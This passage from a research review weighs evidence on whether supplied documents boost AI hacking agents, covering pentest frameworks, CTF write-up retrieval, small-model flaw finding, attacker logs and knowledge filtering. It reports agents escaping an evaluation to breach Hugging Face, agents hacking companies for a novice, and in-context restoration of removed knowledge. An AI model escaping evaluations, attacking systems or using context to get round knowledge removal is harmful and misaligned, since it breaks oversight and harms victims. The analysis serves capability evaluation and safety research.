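| The original challenges were too easy | large | large |

The agent's success rate without documents should be similar with both sets of tools. If it were 70% with structured tools and 30% with the command line, documents might add more in the second case because there was more room for improvement. Detecting a difference between two gains also takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single gain of the same size, because there are four conditions instead of two and each needs about twice as many runs.

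Chacko and colleagues propose a design of this kind. Hugglestone and colleagues plan instead to compare structured tools with a command line across several models. That comparison would measure what structured tools contribute, but it could not test whether feedback replaces the documents unless it also varied them.

### Removing the knowledge base

Many hacking agents can search a knowledge base of techniques, examples or code while they work, rather than receiving a fixed set of documents at the start. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source frameworks for penetration testing, which is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. They ran every framework with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 22 web challenges, twice each. Each success earned 2, 3 or 5 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. They then removed the knowledge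 bases from six of the frameworks and repeated the test.

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successes with (of 44) | Successes without (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

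Four frameworks scored higher without their knowledge bases and two scored lower. Peng and colleagues describe some of the improvements as significant, but the weighted scores make most of them look larger than they are. LuaN1aoAgent's rise from 83 to 90 came from two more successes, one of them on a hard challenge. The six frameworks succeeded 154 times with their knowledge bases and 161 times without. Only Cruiser's number of successes changed by more than two, so the experiment is much better evidence that these knowledge bases didn't help than that they generally did harm.

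The agents also made little use of their knowledge bases. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search in only half of its 44 runs, and searches made up at most 1.8% of its tool calls in any run. Cruiser completed a search in nine runs. Runs in which an agent never consulted the knowledge base provide no evidence about the quality of its documents.

#### Exploit code for a known flaw

CTFSOLVER did benefit from its knowledge base on one challenge. The target ran a version of the Apache web server with a publicly known vulnerability, and the knowledge base included a tested exploit for it. CTFSOLVER succeeded in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither without it. These two successes account for its entire 4-point advantage.

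Thirteen frameworks and two simple coding agents, included for comparison, attempted this challenge in a total of 30 runs. In 17 runs, the agent identified the right CVE but could not exploit it. In five it did not identify the CVE, and in eight it succeeded. Only CTFSOLVER succeeded twice. Both simple coding agents succeeded once without a stored exploit, so DeepSeek V3.2 could sometimes write a working attack by itself, and the stored exploit made success more reliable.

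Stored exploit scripts give an attacker a real advantage, but their success is weak evidence that a model can learn hacking from text. CTFSOLVER runs its scripts automatically against the pages it finds, and Peng and colleagues report that its success here barely depended on the model. This is close to the case of a copied answer. A knowledge base of working exploits can make a system more dangerous without making the model better at hacking.

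### How mismatched text misleads an agent

A search tool usually ranks documents by how closely their wording matches the query. Two websites may use the same login technology but have different flaws, so a document about one can look relevant to the other even when it doesn't help. On one challenge in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition both retrieved material about forging login tokens. The target used such tokens, but the solution lay in the data that a form sent to the server. XBow-Competition spent considerable time on the tokens before abandoning that approach.

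An agent also makes this kind of mistake without documents, but a retrieved document makes it more likely. Each failed attempt then adds more text about the same idea to the context. The agent also has a limited number of steps, so pursuing the wrong flaw leaves fewer for the right one.

Documents can mislead in other ways:

- **Examples that look like a complete list.** Cruiser's knowledge base contained sample passwords. The agent relied on them too heavily and got stuck at the login page, and without them it found the right username and password by trial. This helps to explain why Cruiser improved so much when it lost its knowledge base.
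- **The right subject in too little detail.** On another challenge, a framework retrieved material on the correct type of flaw, but nothing that covered the unusual variant it faced. When the methods in the document failed, the agent concluded that the flaw must be of another type.
- **Advice that the agent forgets.** XBow-Competition once retrieved two relevant pieces of information in a row. It tried the first without success and moved on to other flaws, and never returned to the second.

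Lessons from past attempts can also mislead an agent, because it may turn an accident of one task into a general rule. Chacko and colleagues think this happened in the timing challenge, where the agent did worse with the full documentation than with the templates alone. They attribute the difference to lessons that favoured symbolic execution. This is plausible, but the difference was only one run, with two successes using the templates alone and one using the full documentation. The explanation is also incomplete, since the agent chose symbolic execution even when it had only the tool descriptions.

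Whether a knowledge base helps on balance depends on how often the search finds the right text. Suppose that a matching document adds $g$ points to the success rate, a mismatched one subtracts $l$ points, and a share $m$ of the retrieved documents match. The average effect is

$$m\,g-(1-m)\,l,$$

which is positive only if $m$ is greater than $l/(g+l)$. If a match adds 30 points and a mismatch costs 10, the search has to find the right document more than a quarter of the time. The same documents can then help with a good search and do harm with a poor one. In *KryptoPilot*'s comparison of prompts, people had chosen the relevant paper for GPT-5.1, which removed this problem altogether.

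### Learning from write-ups of past challenges

After a hacking competition, participants often publish write-ups, which explain step by step how they solved a challenge. Write-ups show a method by example, which makes them the closest equivalent in hacking to the translated sentences that helped models with Kalamang. Two projects from 2025 built agents that search write-ups, using models that are now several generations old.

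Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, first tested models' existing knowledge of hacking techniques with questions drawn from 1,084 write-ups. GPT-4o answered 87.8% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice, but only 50.7% when it had to produce the answer itself. The models evidently recognised many techniques that they failed to produce when a situation called for them. In such cases, a retrieved write-up may serve more as a reminder than as new knowledge.

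Ji and colleagues' agent, CTFAgent, searches for relevant techniques when it reads a challenge's code and again when it proposes an attack. It also has better tools than earlier agents, including a program that can interact with a remote server in real time. They tested it with GPT-4-Turbo, once per challenge, and then removed each part in turn.

| Challenges solved | Basic tools, no retrieval | Basic tools, retrieval | Better tools, no retrieval | Better tools, retrieval |
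|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (100 challenges) | 39 | 61 | 59 | 73 |
| NYU CTF Bench (200 challenges) | 8 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

With the better tools, retrieval added 14 points on InterCode-CTF, a set of fairly easy challenges, and 2.5 points on the harder NYU CTF Bench. On InterCode-CTF, it raised the number of solved challenges from 59 to 73, while the number where the agent at least identified the flaw rose less, from 76 to 82. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped the agent carry out attacks as well as choose them.

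The 14-point gain may not all come from general technique. The write-ups came from hundreds of public competitions, as did the test challenges, and any overlap would have let the agent retrieve solutions to the challenges themselves. The baseline was probably also weak. Another agent had already solved nearly all of InterCode-CTF without write-up retrieval by the end of 2024, so better elicitation might have produced much of the same gain, though the two agents may have used different models.

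The table also allows a rough test of the feedback hypothesis, because CTFAgent's better tools give the agent more immediate feedback. If feedback can replace documents, retrieval should help less with the better tools. On InterCode-CTF, retrieval added 14 solved challenges with the better tools and 22 with the basic ones, as the hypothesis predicts. On NYU CTF Bench, it added five with the better tools and none with the basic ones. The two results don't consistently support the hypothesis. The comparison is loose, because the figures with neither retrieval nor the better tools come from other agents, and the better tools brought new functions and written hints as well as feedback.

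In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) took more care to avoid leaked solutions. They collected 1,298 write-ups and excluded those from CSAW, the competition that supplied the challenges in NYU CTF Bench. Their agent adds a retrieval system to D-CIPHER. The system searches for write-ups, checks whether they are relevant, and turns them into a hint for the agent. It also rejects hints that the retrieved text does not support.

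| Success on NYU CTF Bench | Without write-ups | With write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 22.0% with a more elaborate search that also used a map of related concepts. The differences are too small to give much support to Shao and colleagues' claims that this is a new record and that stronger models benefit more from added knowledge. A change of 2 points is four challenges out of 200, and with the standard search, the total across all five models rose only from 127 to 129 successes in 1,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain is close to the 2.5 points that retrieval added to CTFAgent's score on the same benchmark, which suggests that write-ups helped little on these harder challenges.

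One case looks like learning by analogy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a challenge about a flawed cipher after the system retrieved write-ups on similar mistakes in other ciphers. No other agent in the comparison solved it. A single success could be luck, and the model might already have known about these mistakes.

The choice of documents mattered more than their quantity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 19.0% with no documents, but it fell to 17.5% when the researchers replaced the write-ups with 4,656 pieces of code, and to 16.0% with 135 short attack scripts. The rate was lowest, at 15.5%, with a combined collection that still included the useful write-ups but gave the search more irrelevant material to choose from. Even with write-ups alone, only 43.8% of the documents the search retrieved passed the relevance check.

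The stage at which the agent gets help may also matter. By default, the system gave hints to the part of the agent that carries out each step. When the system gave them to the planning part instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 17.0%. Shao and colleagues suggest that general planning relies mostly on what the model already knows, while individual steps require specific details that a write-up can supply.

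### Demonstrations of how to use a tool

EnIGMA, a hacking agent first released in 2024, uses few-shot examples to show the model how to operate complicated tools. It also gives the model interactive programs for debugging and for talking to servers, and it summarises long outputs to save space in the context. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that EnIGMA solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, compared with about 4% for the benchmark's original agent.

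That improvement came from the whole system, so it does not show how much the demonstrations contributed. Like the instructions that came with Incalmo, the demonstrations would be of little use without the tools they explain. But they could matter a great deal if the model would otherwise use those tools incorrectly or not at all.

An evaluator could measure the effect of a demonstration by keeping the tools the same and comparing three prompts: one with a written description of the tools, one with an equally long demonstration of an unrelated program, and one with the demonstration of the tools. If that demonstration only shows how to start a debugger and read its output, a gain would mostly reflect better elicitation, since the model would still have to find the flaw and devise the attack. A demonstration that solves a similar challenge in full also supplies a method, so the evaluator should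 count it among the supplied documents.

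## Comparing weaker and stronger models

On general tasks, a small model with skill files can narrowly outscore a larger one without them. If the same is true of hacking, restricting access to the strongest models is less effective than it seems, because anyone can download a weaker model and put a hacking manual in its prompt.

A weak model with documents may match a strong model without them, but the gap remains if the strong model gains just as much from the same documents. In *SkillsBench*, the small model's lead over a larger model without the files disappeared once the larger one had them too. An attacker who can use both models has no reason to give documents only to the weaker one.

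### Code structure for four models

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) make the most direct comparison in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They had four models look for security flaws in the code of a real gateway product, which passes requests to language models. The code was public, but nobody had published the flaws when the models scanned it, so the models could not have memorised reports of them. Each model reviewed about 150 files selected by a simple filter, then rechecked its own findings. A model from a different family reviewed the findings that survived, and a new finding counted only after a working demonstration reproduced the flaw.

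The minimal prompt contained only a request to find vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a severity scale, a table of about 27 types of vulnerability and advice on avoiding false alarms. Other conditions added material to the engineered prompt. The main addition was a map of the code's structure, which listed where outside requests enter, which functions call each other and where an attacker's input might reach a sensitive operation. Galea Curmi and Wilde built this map with CodeQL, a code analysis tool, and a second version with another tool, Trailmark. Another condition supplied the project's documentation and configuration files instead of the map.

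| Confirmed flaws, average of two runs | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL map | Engineered prompt and Trailmark map | Engineered prompt and project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 | 23 | 17.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 | 73.5 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 | 91 | 84 |

Their main conclusion is that added context helps weaker models most. Switching from the minimal prompt to the engineered prompt with the CodeQL map raised the number of confirmed flaws by 96% for Gemma-4-31B, 38% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5, but did not change it for GPT-5.5. However, the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger starting count. Finding 12 more flaws is a 92% increase from 13 but only a 15% increase from 80. In absolute terms, the three weaker models found 12.5, 11.5 and 14.5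 more flaws, so Composer-2.5 gained the most although it was the strongest of the three.

Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that this comparison also changes the prompt and the map at the same time. The engineered prompt alone added 8 flaws to Gemma-4-31B's result, 41 to GLM-5.1's, 19 to Composer-2.5's and 6.5 to GPT-5.5's. Adding the CodeQL map then raised Gemma-4-31B's result by 4.5, but lowered GLM-5.1's by 29.5, Composer-2.5's by 4.5 and GPT-5.5's by 6.5.

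Neither prompt is a good baseline for the four-condition design. The minimal prompt leaves out ordinary good instructions, and the engineered prompt includes a list of vulnerability types, which is security knowledge and should count as a document. GLM-5.1's increase from 30.5 to 71.5 therefore combines the effects of elicitation and documentation in unknown proportions.

#### Why the map seemed to hurt GLM-5.1

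The CodeQL map probably did not cause GLM-5.1's drop of 29.5 flaws. The results for the engineered prompt alone come from another part of the study, where runs were much more expensive. Those runs cost about $71 each for GLM-5.1, compared with $24 with the CodeQL map and $13 to $15 with the other kinds of added material. For Composer-2.5, they cost about $20, compared with $5 to $7 with added material. Both models also found fewer flaws with every kind of added material than with the engineered prompt alone, and there is no obvious reason why a few project files would make GLM-5.1 find 40 fewer flaws. The two models may have done more work in the expensive runs, though billing differences could explain some of the extra cost.

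Comparing the CodeQL map with the project files avoids this problem, because both belong to the same experiment and use the same prompt. Gemma-4-31B found 8 more flaws with the map than with the project files, GLM-5.1 found 10.5 more and Composer-2.5 found 18 more, while GPT-5.5 found 4 fewer. These results support the claim that weaker models benefit more, but those for the Trailmark map do not. Its gains over the project files were 5.5 flaws for Gemma-4-31B, 9 for GLM-5.1, 4.5 for Composer-2.5 and 7 for GPT-5.5, with no clear relation to the strength of the model. The two maps shared less than a third of their facts, so the result may depend on what a map includes. The study also does not control for length.

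#### Two runs per condition

With only two runs per condition, chance could account for many of these differences. GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws in one run with the CodeQL map and 55 in the other, which is 7 fewer and 30 more than in the corresponding runs with the minimal prompt. GPT-5.5's average stayed at 80, but its count fell by 10 in the first run and rose by 10 in the second, according to the study's table of individual runs (the study's text gives −17 and +5 instead). Across the experiment's eight conditions, GPT-5.5's two runs per condition differed by about 16 flaws on average, which is more than any difference between conditions in its row above. Gemma-4-31B's runs differed by only about 2, so its gain of 4.5 from the CodeQL map is more credible.

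A second test measured whether models could find the known flaw in each of 21 files from CyberGym, the benchmark of past vulnerabilities. With the CodeQL map, the number of flaws found rose from 17 to 19 for Composer-2.5, from 14 to 15 for GPT-5.5, from 8 to 10 for GLM-5.1 and from 4 to 5 for Gemma-4-31B. This is slight evidence that the map helps, but gains of one or two files could be due to chance, and they were no larger for the weaker models. The flaws were also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

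#### What the map could and could not replace

The CodeQL map didn't help GPT-5.5, even though the model had more flaws left to find. In a wider comparison of 24 combinations of model and harness, the models found 265 confirmed flaws between them, and GPT-5.5 found about a third of these in an average run. The map probably didn't help because it was redundant. It contains nothing that a model couldn't work out from the code itself, so it mostly saves effort, like a network diagram that lets an agent finish within its token budget. A report on a new attack technique would be a different kind of document, and the study did not test one.

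The results are mixed on whether text can lift a weak model to a strong one's level. GLM-5.1 with the engineered prompt came within 9 flaws of GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt, and Composer-2.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 even when both had the engineered prompt. But Gemma-4-31B's best result was below GLM-5.1's worst. Some of the gaps may be due to the software, since GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Composer-2.5 in Cursor, and the other two in a simple open-source harness. Strength on this task also doesn't follow size or price. In the wider comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 found 96 flaws per run, more than GPT-5.5 (86.5) or Claude Opus 5 (76.5).

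Weaker models may also be worse at fetching the information they need. In one condition, an agent received a short version of the Trailmark map and a tool for looking up the rest. GPT-5.5 used the tool on every batch of files, while Gemma-4-31B used it on only 3 of 32 batches in each run. Gemma found 17 flaws on average in this condition, compared with 23 when its prompt contained the whole map.

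### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. For example, Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had independently written a working attack on another operating system, FreeBSD.

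Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could produce much of the same analysis. He showed eight cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told them which data came from the network, and asked whether the code was secure. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model recovered the full explanation and another recovered part.

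Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities automatically. His conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model is also an argument for AISLE's product.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, objects that these prompts gave the models much of what they would otherwise have had to find. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, and showing a model the right function tells it where to look. The OpenBSD prompt also pointed to the kind of arithmetic problem involved. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have this information, just as they would not have the page hints in *AgentCyberRange*. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they had to search for themselves.

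#### False alarms

A model that calls every function vulnerable will find every flaw it is shown. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired version. Seven models flagged the flawed function in all 20 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 13 of 19. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives

$$100\% - 68\% = 32 \text{ points},$$

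where a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 0 and a perfect one 100. The result of eight out of eight is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The average also hides large differences, since one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right in all six of its runs.

#### Searching without being told where to look

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried to remove the hint about location. He built a simple scanner that has a model write a security summary of every file, search the file for flaws and review its findings several times. Given the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18 runs.

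Three of these models had also taken the earlier test with the repaired function. When they saw only the function, they flagged the flawed version in 9 of 9 runs and the repaired one in 4 of 9. With the scanner, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 9. The gap between correct and false reports was 5 in 9 in both tests, so they distinguished flawed code from repaired code about equally well, even with far more text to search. But the second test did not count false alarms about anything else in the file.

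Fort also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He and his colleagues checked the top 30 to 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants and reported several bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Fort does not claim in the follow-up to have found the OpenBSD flaw again.

An independent test shows how much sorting such a scan requires. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who also sells a course on this kind of work, ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models small enough for a home computer. Both models found the flaw when they scanned the right file alone, but missed it in their first scan of all the files. Gemma-4-31B found it in all 17 repeat scans of that file, so its miss was probably bad luck. GPT-OSS-20B's finding passed the review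 in 11 of 14 further attempts.

False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Gemma-4-31B's first scan reported 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw Mythos had found. clearbluejar then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which cut the list to 5. When the model was given a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the report in all five tries. The weights did not change, so the extra step brought out an ability to reject false alarms that the model had not used in the first scan.

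Scanning repeatedly can make up for some of a weak model's unreliability, but each scan also produces new false alarms, so the attacker saves money on the model and spends more time checking its reports.

#### The same model with different instructions

The scanner's prompts contain worked examples of bugs and questions designed for common memory errors, so they are partly documents, and nobody has tested the scanner without them. A test by Semgrep, another company that sells code scanning, allows a rough comparison. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Semgrep pointed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several other models to the files with the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and simply asked for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep named the function.

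GPT-5.4 was also in Fort's test, where it found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the same file. Since the weights were presumably the same, the instructions or the harness must have caused most of the difference in results. GPT-5.4 probably had the ability already, because this flaw is a textbook case of copying too much data into a fixed-size buffer, and models will have seen many like it in training. Semgrep's result looks like a weak baseline, but that does not mean better prompts would have revealed the much subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

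#### Exploiting the flaws

None of this work shows that a small model can match Mythos at building attacks. Fort asked his models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The models often gave plausible answers, but none proposed the method Mythos had used to get around a limit on the size of the attack, and nobody ran their proposals. Fort suggests that tools would narrow the gap.

Stronger models did far better than weaker ones in *ExploitGym*, which gave agents tools, a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites a similar result from ExploitBench, a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview reached full control on 16 to 18 of 41 bugs, compared with 1 or 2 for GPT-5.5. Showing a model the flaw may make finding it much easier, but most of the difficulty of exploiting it remains.

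### How far the baseline has risen

As models improve, they score higher without documents, which leaves less room for documents to help. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on the public Cybench tasks rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, so the most that documents could add fell from 90 points to 18. It also reports that leading models scored near zero on Irregular's own hard tasks, which are kept private to avoid contamination, until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

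Some of the gains may come from the harness rather than the weights, because Irregular changed both the harness and the models over the period. The post attributes the increase to better reasoning, training data and tools without separating their effects. It also says that models still depended on people to set goals and correct mistakes in real intrusions, which is no longer true of all models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Talos, Cisco's security research group, cites the incident as evidence that agents can find and combine real vulnerabilities by themselves.

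The change is clearest where people and agents attempted the same challenges. In an earlier RAND experiment, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding.

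The models, the harness and the human role all changed between the two experiments, so the improvement can't be attributed to better weights alone. A chatbot needs its user to run commands and report the results, while Claude Code runs them and sees the results itself. The 2025 models may already have had some of the ability but been unable to use it in a chat window. For assessing documents, the cause matters less than the fact that a current agent succeeds at these challenges without any manual. An evaluator who added one would measure a gain of about zero, however good the manual was.

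Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had left on a target. Leftover files or changed settings can act like a supplied document, because the second model reads them and skips some of the work. Evaluators have to reset every target between runs, or the baseline will include unintended help from earlier runs.

On AISI's 20-hour simulated network, models already succeeded without supplied documents if they had a large enough token budget. According to Sperisen and colleagues, AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that networks without active defenders may also soon be too easy for the best models. They recommend tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. These tests are more expensive to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

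Documents can still help strong models that solve many old challenges without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that solved the RAND challenges, had to read the invented rules in the test by Sha and colleagues before it could apply them, and hints about the target helped GPT-5.5 in *AgentCyberRange*. Strong models seem to need fewer reminders and general methods but still benefit from facts about a particular target and from anything published after their training. Testing whether documents still help them requires new material.

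### What attackers give their agents

Real attacks also provide evidence on whether strong models still need written help. In a 2025 extortion campaign, the operator kept written instructions in a file for Claude Code. In 2026, the security researchers OALABS recovered logs of an attacker who seems to have needed much less. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS analysed more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions from a server the attacker had taken over. Many of his prompts were vague, and the agents filled in the gaps by researching exposed services, identifying possible vulnerabilities and writing exploits. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* also describes him as a novice and reports that he broke into 14 organisations.

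These two cases can't establish a trend in which attackers had to write instructions in 2025 and no longer did a year later. The operators differed in skill and aims, and they used different models against different targets. Both cases are known because the attacks succeeded and someone found the evidence, so they can't show how often other attacks with similar prompts failed. Nobody reran either campaign with the written instructions added or removed.

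Also, an agent given a vague prompt may still have worked from documents. An agent that researches a service online can read vulnerability reports or published exploits that its user has never heard of. The novice supplied little text himself, but his agents may have collected a lot. His case is evidence that a person no longer has to find the right document, but the model may still need one.

An instruction file may contain no hacking knowledge, just the operator's preferences, a list of targets or notes on earlier progress. Only some of this content would count as supplied documents in a test, and an evaluator would need to read the file to know which.

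#### The logs collected by Talos

Talos has a wider set of logs and files that attackers left behind while using AI tools. The set includes long written instructions and vague prompts from the same period.

| Case | What the operator supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who stole passwords and keys from websites | A detailed instruction file, public research and exploit code for a known flaw | Data from 54 targets |
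| Hephaestus, an automated attack system | 15 playbooks and more than a dozen specialised agent roles | Several break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |
| Operator who targeted video-streaming services | Mostly goals, with passwords and occasional hints | Access to stored recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
| Apparent novice seeking rewards for reported flaws | Broad requests to find serious flaws | Some flaws found, with reports that Talos considers likely to be of low value |

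These cases don't show a move away from written instructions. Hephaestus, one of the most automated systems in the set, also has some of the most written guidance. The operator with the streaming targets provided very little, but his agent still carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions and wrote its own tools.

The operators who supplied more text seem to have achieved more, but the text may not be the reason. Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. A skilled attacker is more likely to write a good playbook, but also to notice when the agent has gone wrong, choose a promising target and repair a broken tool. The logs therefore don't show how much the playbook helped and how much the attacker's own skill did. Talos also selected the cases to show a range of behaviour, so they don't indicate how common each approach is.

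The case of the operator who collected passwords and keys comes closest to showing that documents can make up for missing skill. Talos judges him a novice or intermediate programmer who was better at running attacks than at developing them. His agent turned public research and existing exploit code into a system for attacking many websites, though some of its features did not work as described. The public code already contained the hardest part, as did the stored exploit that helped CTFSOLVER, so his success is weak evidence that the model learned how to hack from the text.

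An evaluator could still use a recovered instruction file as the supplied document in the four-condition design, testing an older and a newer model on copies of vulnerable systems. The results would show whether the file helps the newer model less than the older one, without differences in operator skill affecting the comparison.

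## Testing models from which knowledge has been removed

An evaluator often cannot tell whether a document taught a model something or reminded it of its training. Sha and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing rules, but an invented checksum is much simpler than a real field such as virology or hacking.

Researchers can also remove a real subject from a model and check with ordinary questions that the model no longer knows it. If the model answers correctly once the same material appears in its context, it cannot simply be recalling what it learned in training. Comparing it with a model trained in the same way, but with nothing removed, shows how much of the lost performance the material restores.

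### Unlearning and data filtering

Data filtering removes material from the training data before the model is trained. Unlearning suppresses knowledge that a trained model already has, usually through further training that makes the model perform badly on the unwanted subject while preserving its performance on others. Unlearning takes far less compute, because filtering requires training a new model from scratch.

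Filtering knowledge out of the training data gives a better test of documents than unlearning, which may only hide the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) compared the two approaches. Knowledge suppressed after training could return without the model being shown it again, so it must have stayed in the weights. Filtered knowledge did not return in this way. If an unlearned model succeeds with a document, the document may have reminded it of what it had learned. A filtered model has much less to be reminded of, so its success is better evidence that it used the text itself.

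*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that deliberately keeps hazardous knowledge in the weights. The model learns to use that knowledge only when the software running it adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. Such a model is a useful control because a sound test of whether documents supply missing capabilities should distinguish it from a filtered model that scores equally badly without the documents.

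Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. An evaluator therefore has to confirm that a filtered model fails without the document.

### The argument of UnUnlearning

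Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal would not stop a model from using the removed knowledge. They define ununlearning as a process in which "previously removed or never learned knowledge" enters a model through in-context learning. In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat M$ the model after removal and $\hat X$ a set of inputs about the removed subject. Their claim is that with a suitable prompt,

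$$\hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X) \approx M(\hat X).$$

Their example is a model that must not reason about tigers. Suppose a cat is defined as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, a user can restore it in one sentence by telling the model that a big, striped cat is called a tiger. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the concepts "big" and "striped", and then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

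The strictest standard for unlearning, exact unlearning, requires the result to be indistinguishable from a model that never trained on the data. No method could remove more. But a model that never saw a tiger can still understand a description of one, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, since a harmless-looking question can be dangerous in a particular context.

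They did not run an experiment, and the argument depends on assumptions that may not always hold:

- **The removed knowledge can be built from what remains.** This is true of a tiger, which takes one sentence to define. It is less obvious for a skill such as getting an unreliable exploit to work. Shumailov and colleagues themselves note that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description.
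- **The model can use a long explanation.** GPT-5.1 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks in *CL-bench*, although the context contained the information it needed.
- **Somebody can write the prompt.** The user who describes the tiger already knows what a tiger is. An attacker has to find the missing knowledge in a form that the model can use.

The formula also puts no limit on the prompt, so a model that copies the answer from the prompt would satisfy it. The argument is more interesting when the prompt supplies a definition and the model has to work out the rest.

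### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on models that had never seen most of the material related to biological weapons. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of this subject but to remain normal otherwise. They measured that knowledge indirectly, using the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover the background to dangerous work, because publishing questions about the work itself would help attackers.

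The filter first searched about 410 million documents for roughly 6,000 specialist terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. A small language model could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. The strong version of the filter skipped this review and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak version used the review only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

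The researchers trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Every model had 6.9 billion weights, and the training differed only in the filtering.

| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% | 25% |

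The two biology rows differ because the options in a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the answer. On the original WMDP biology set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. In the second row, the model never saw the options side by side, and the strong filter lowered its score to chance.

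The filter removed all the knowledge that this test could detect, but there was little to remove, since the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing in the second row. A leading commercial model contains far more of this knowledge.

#### With the book open

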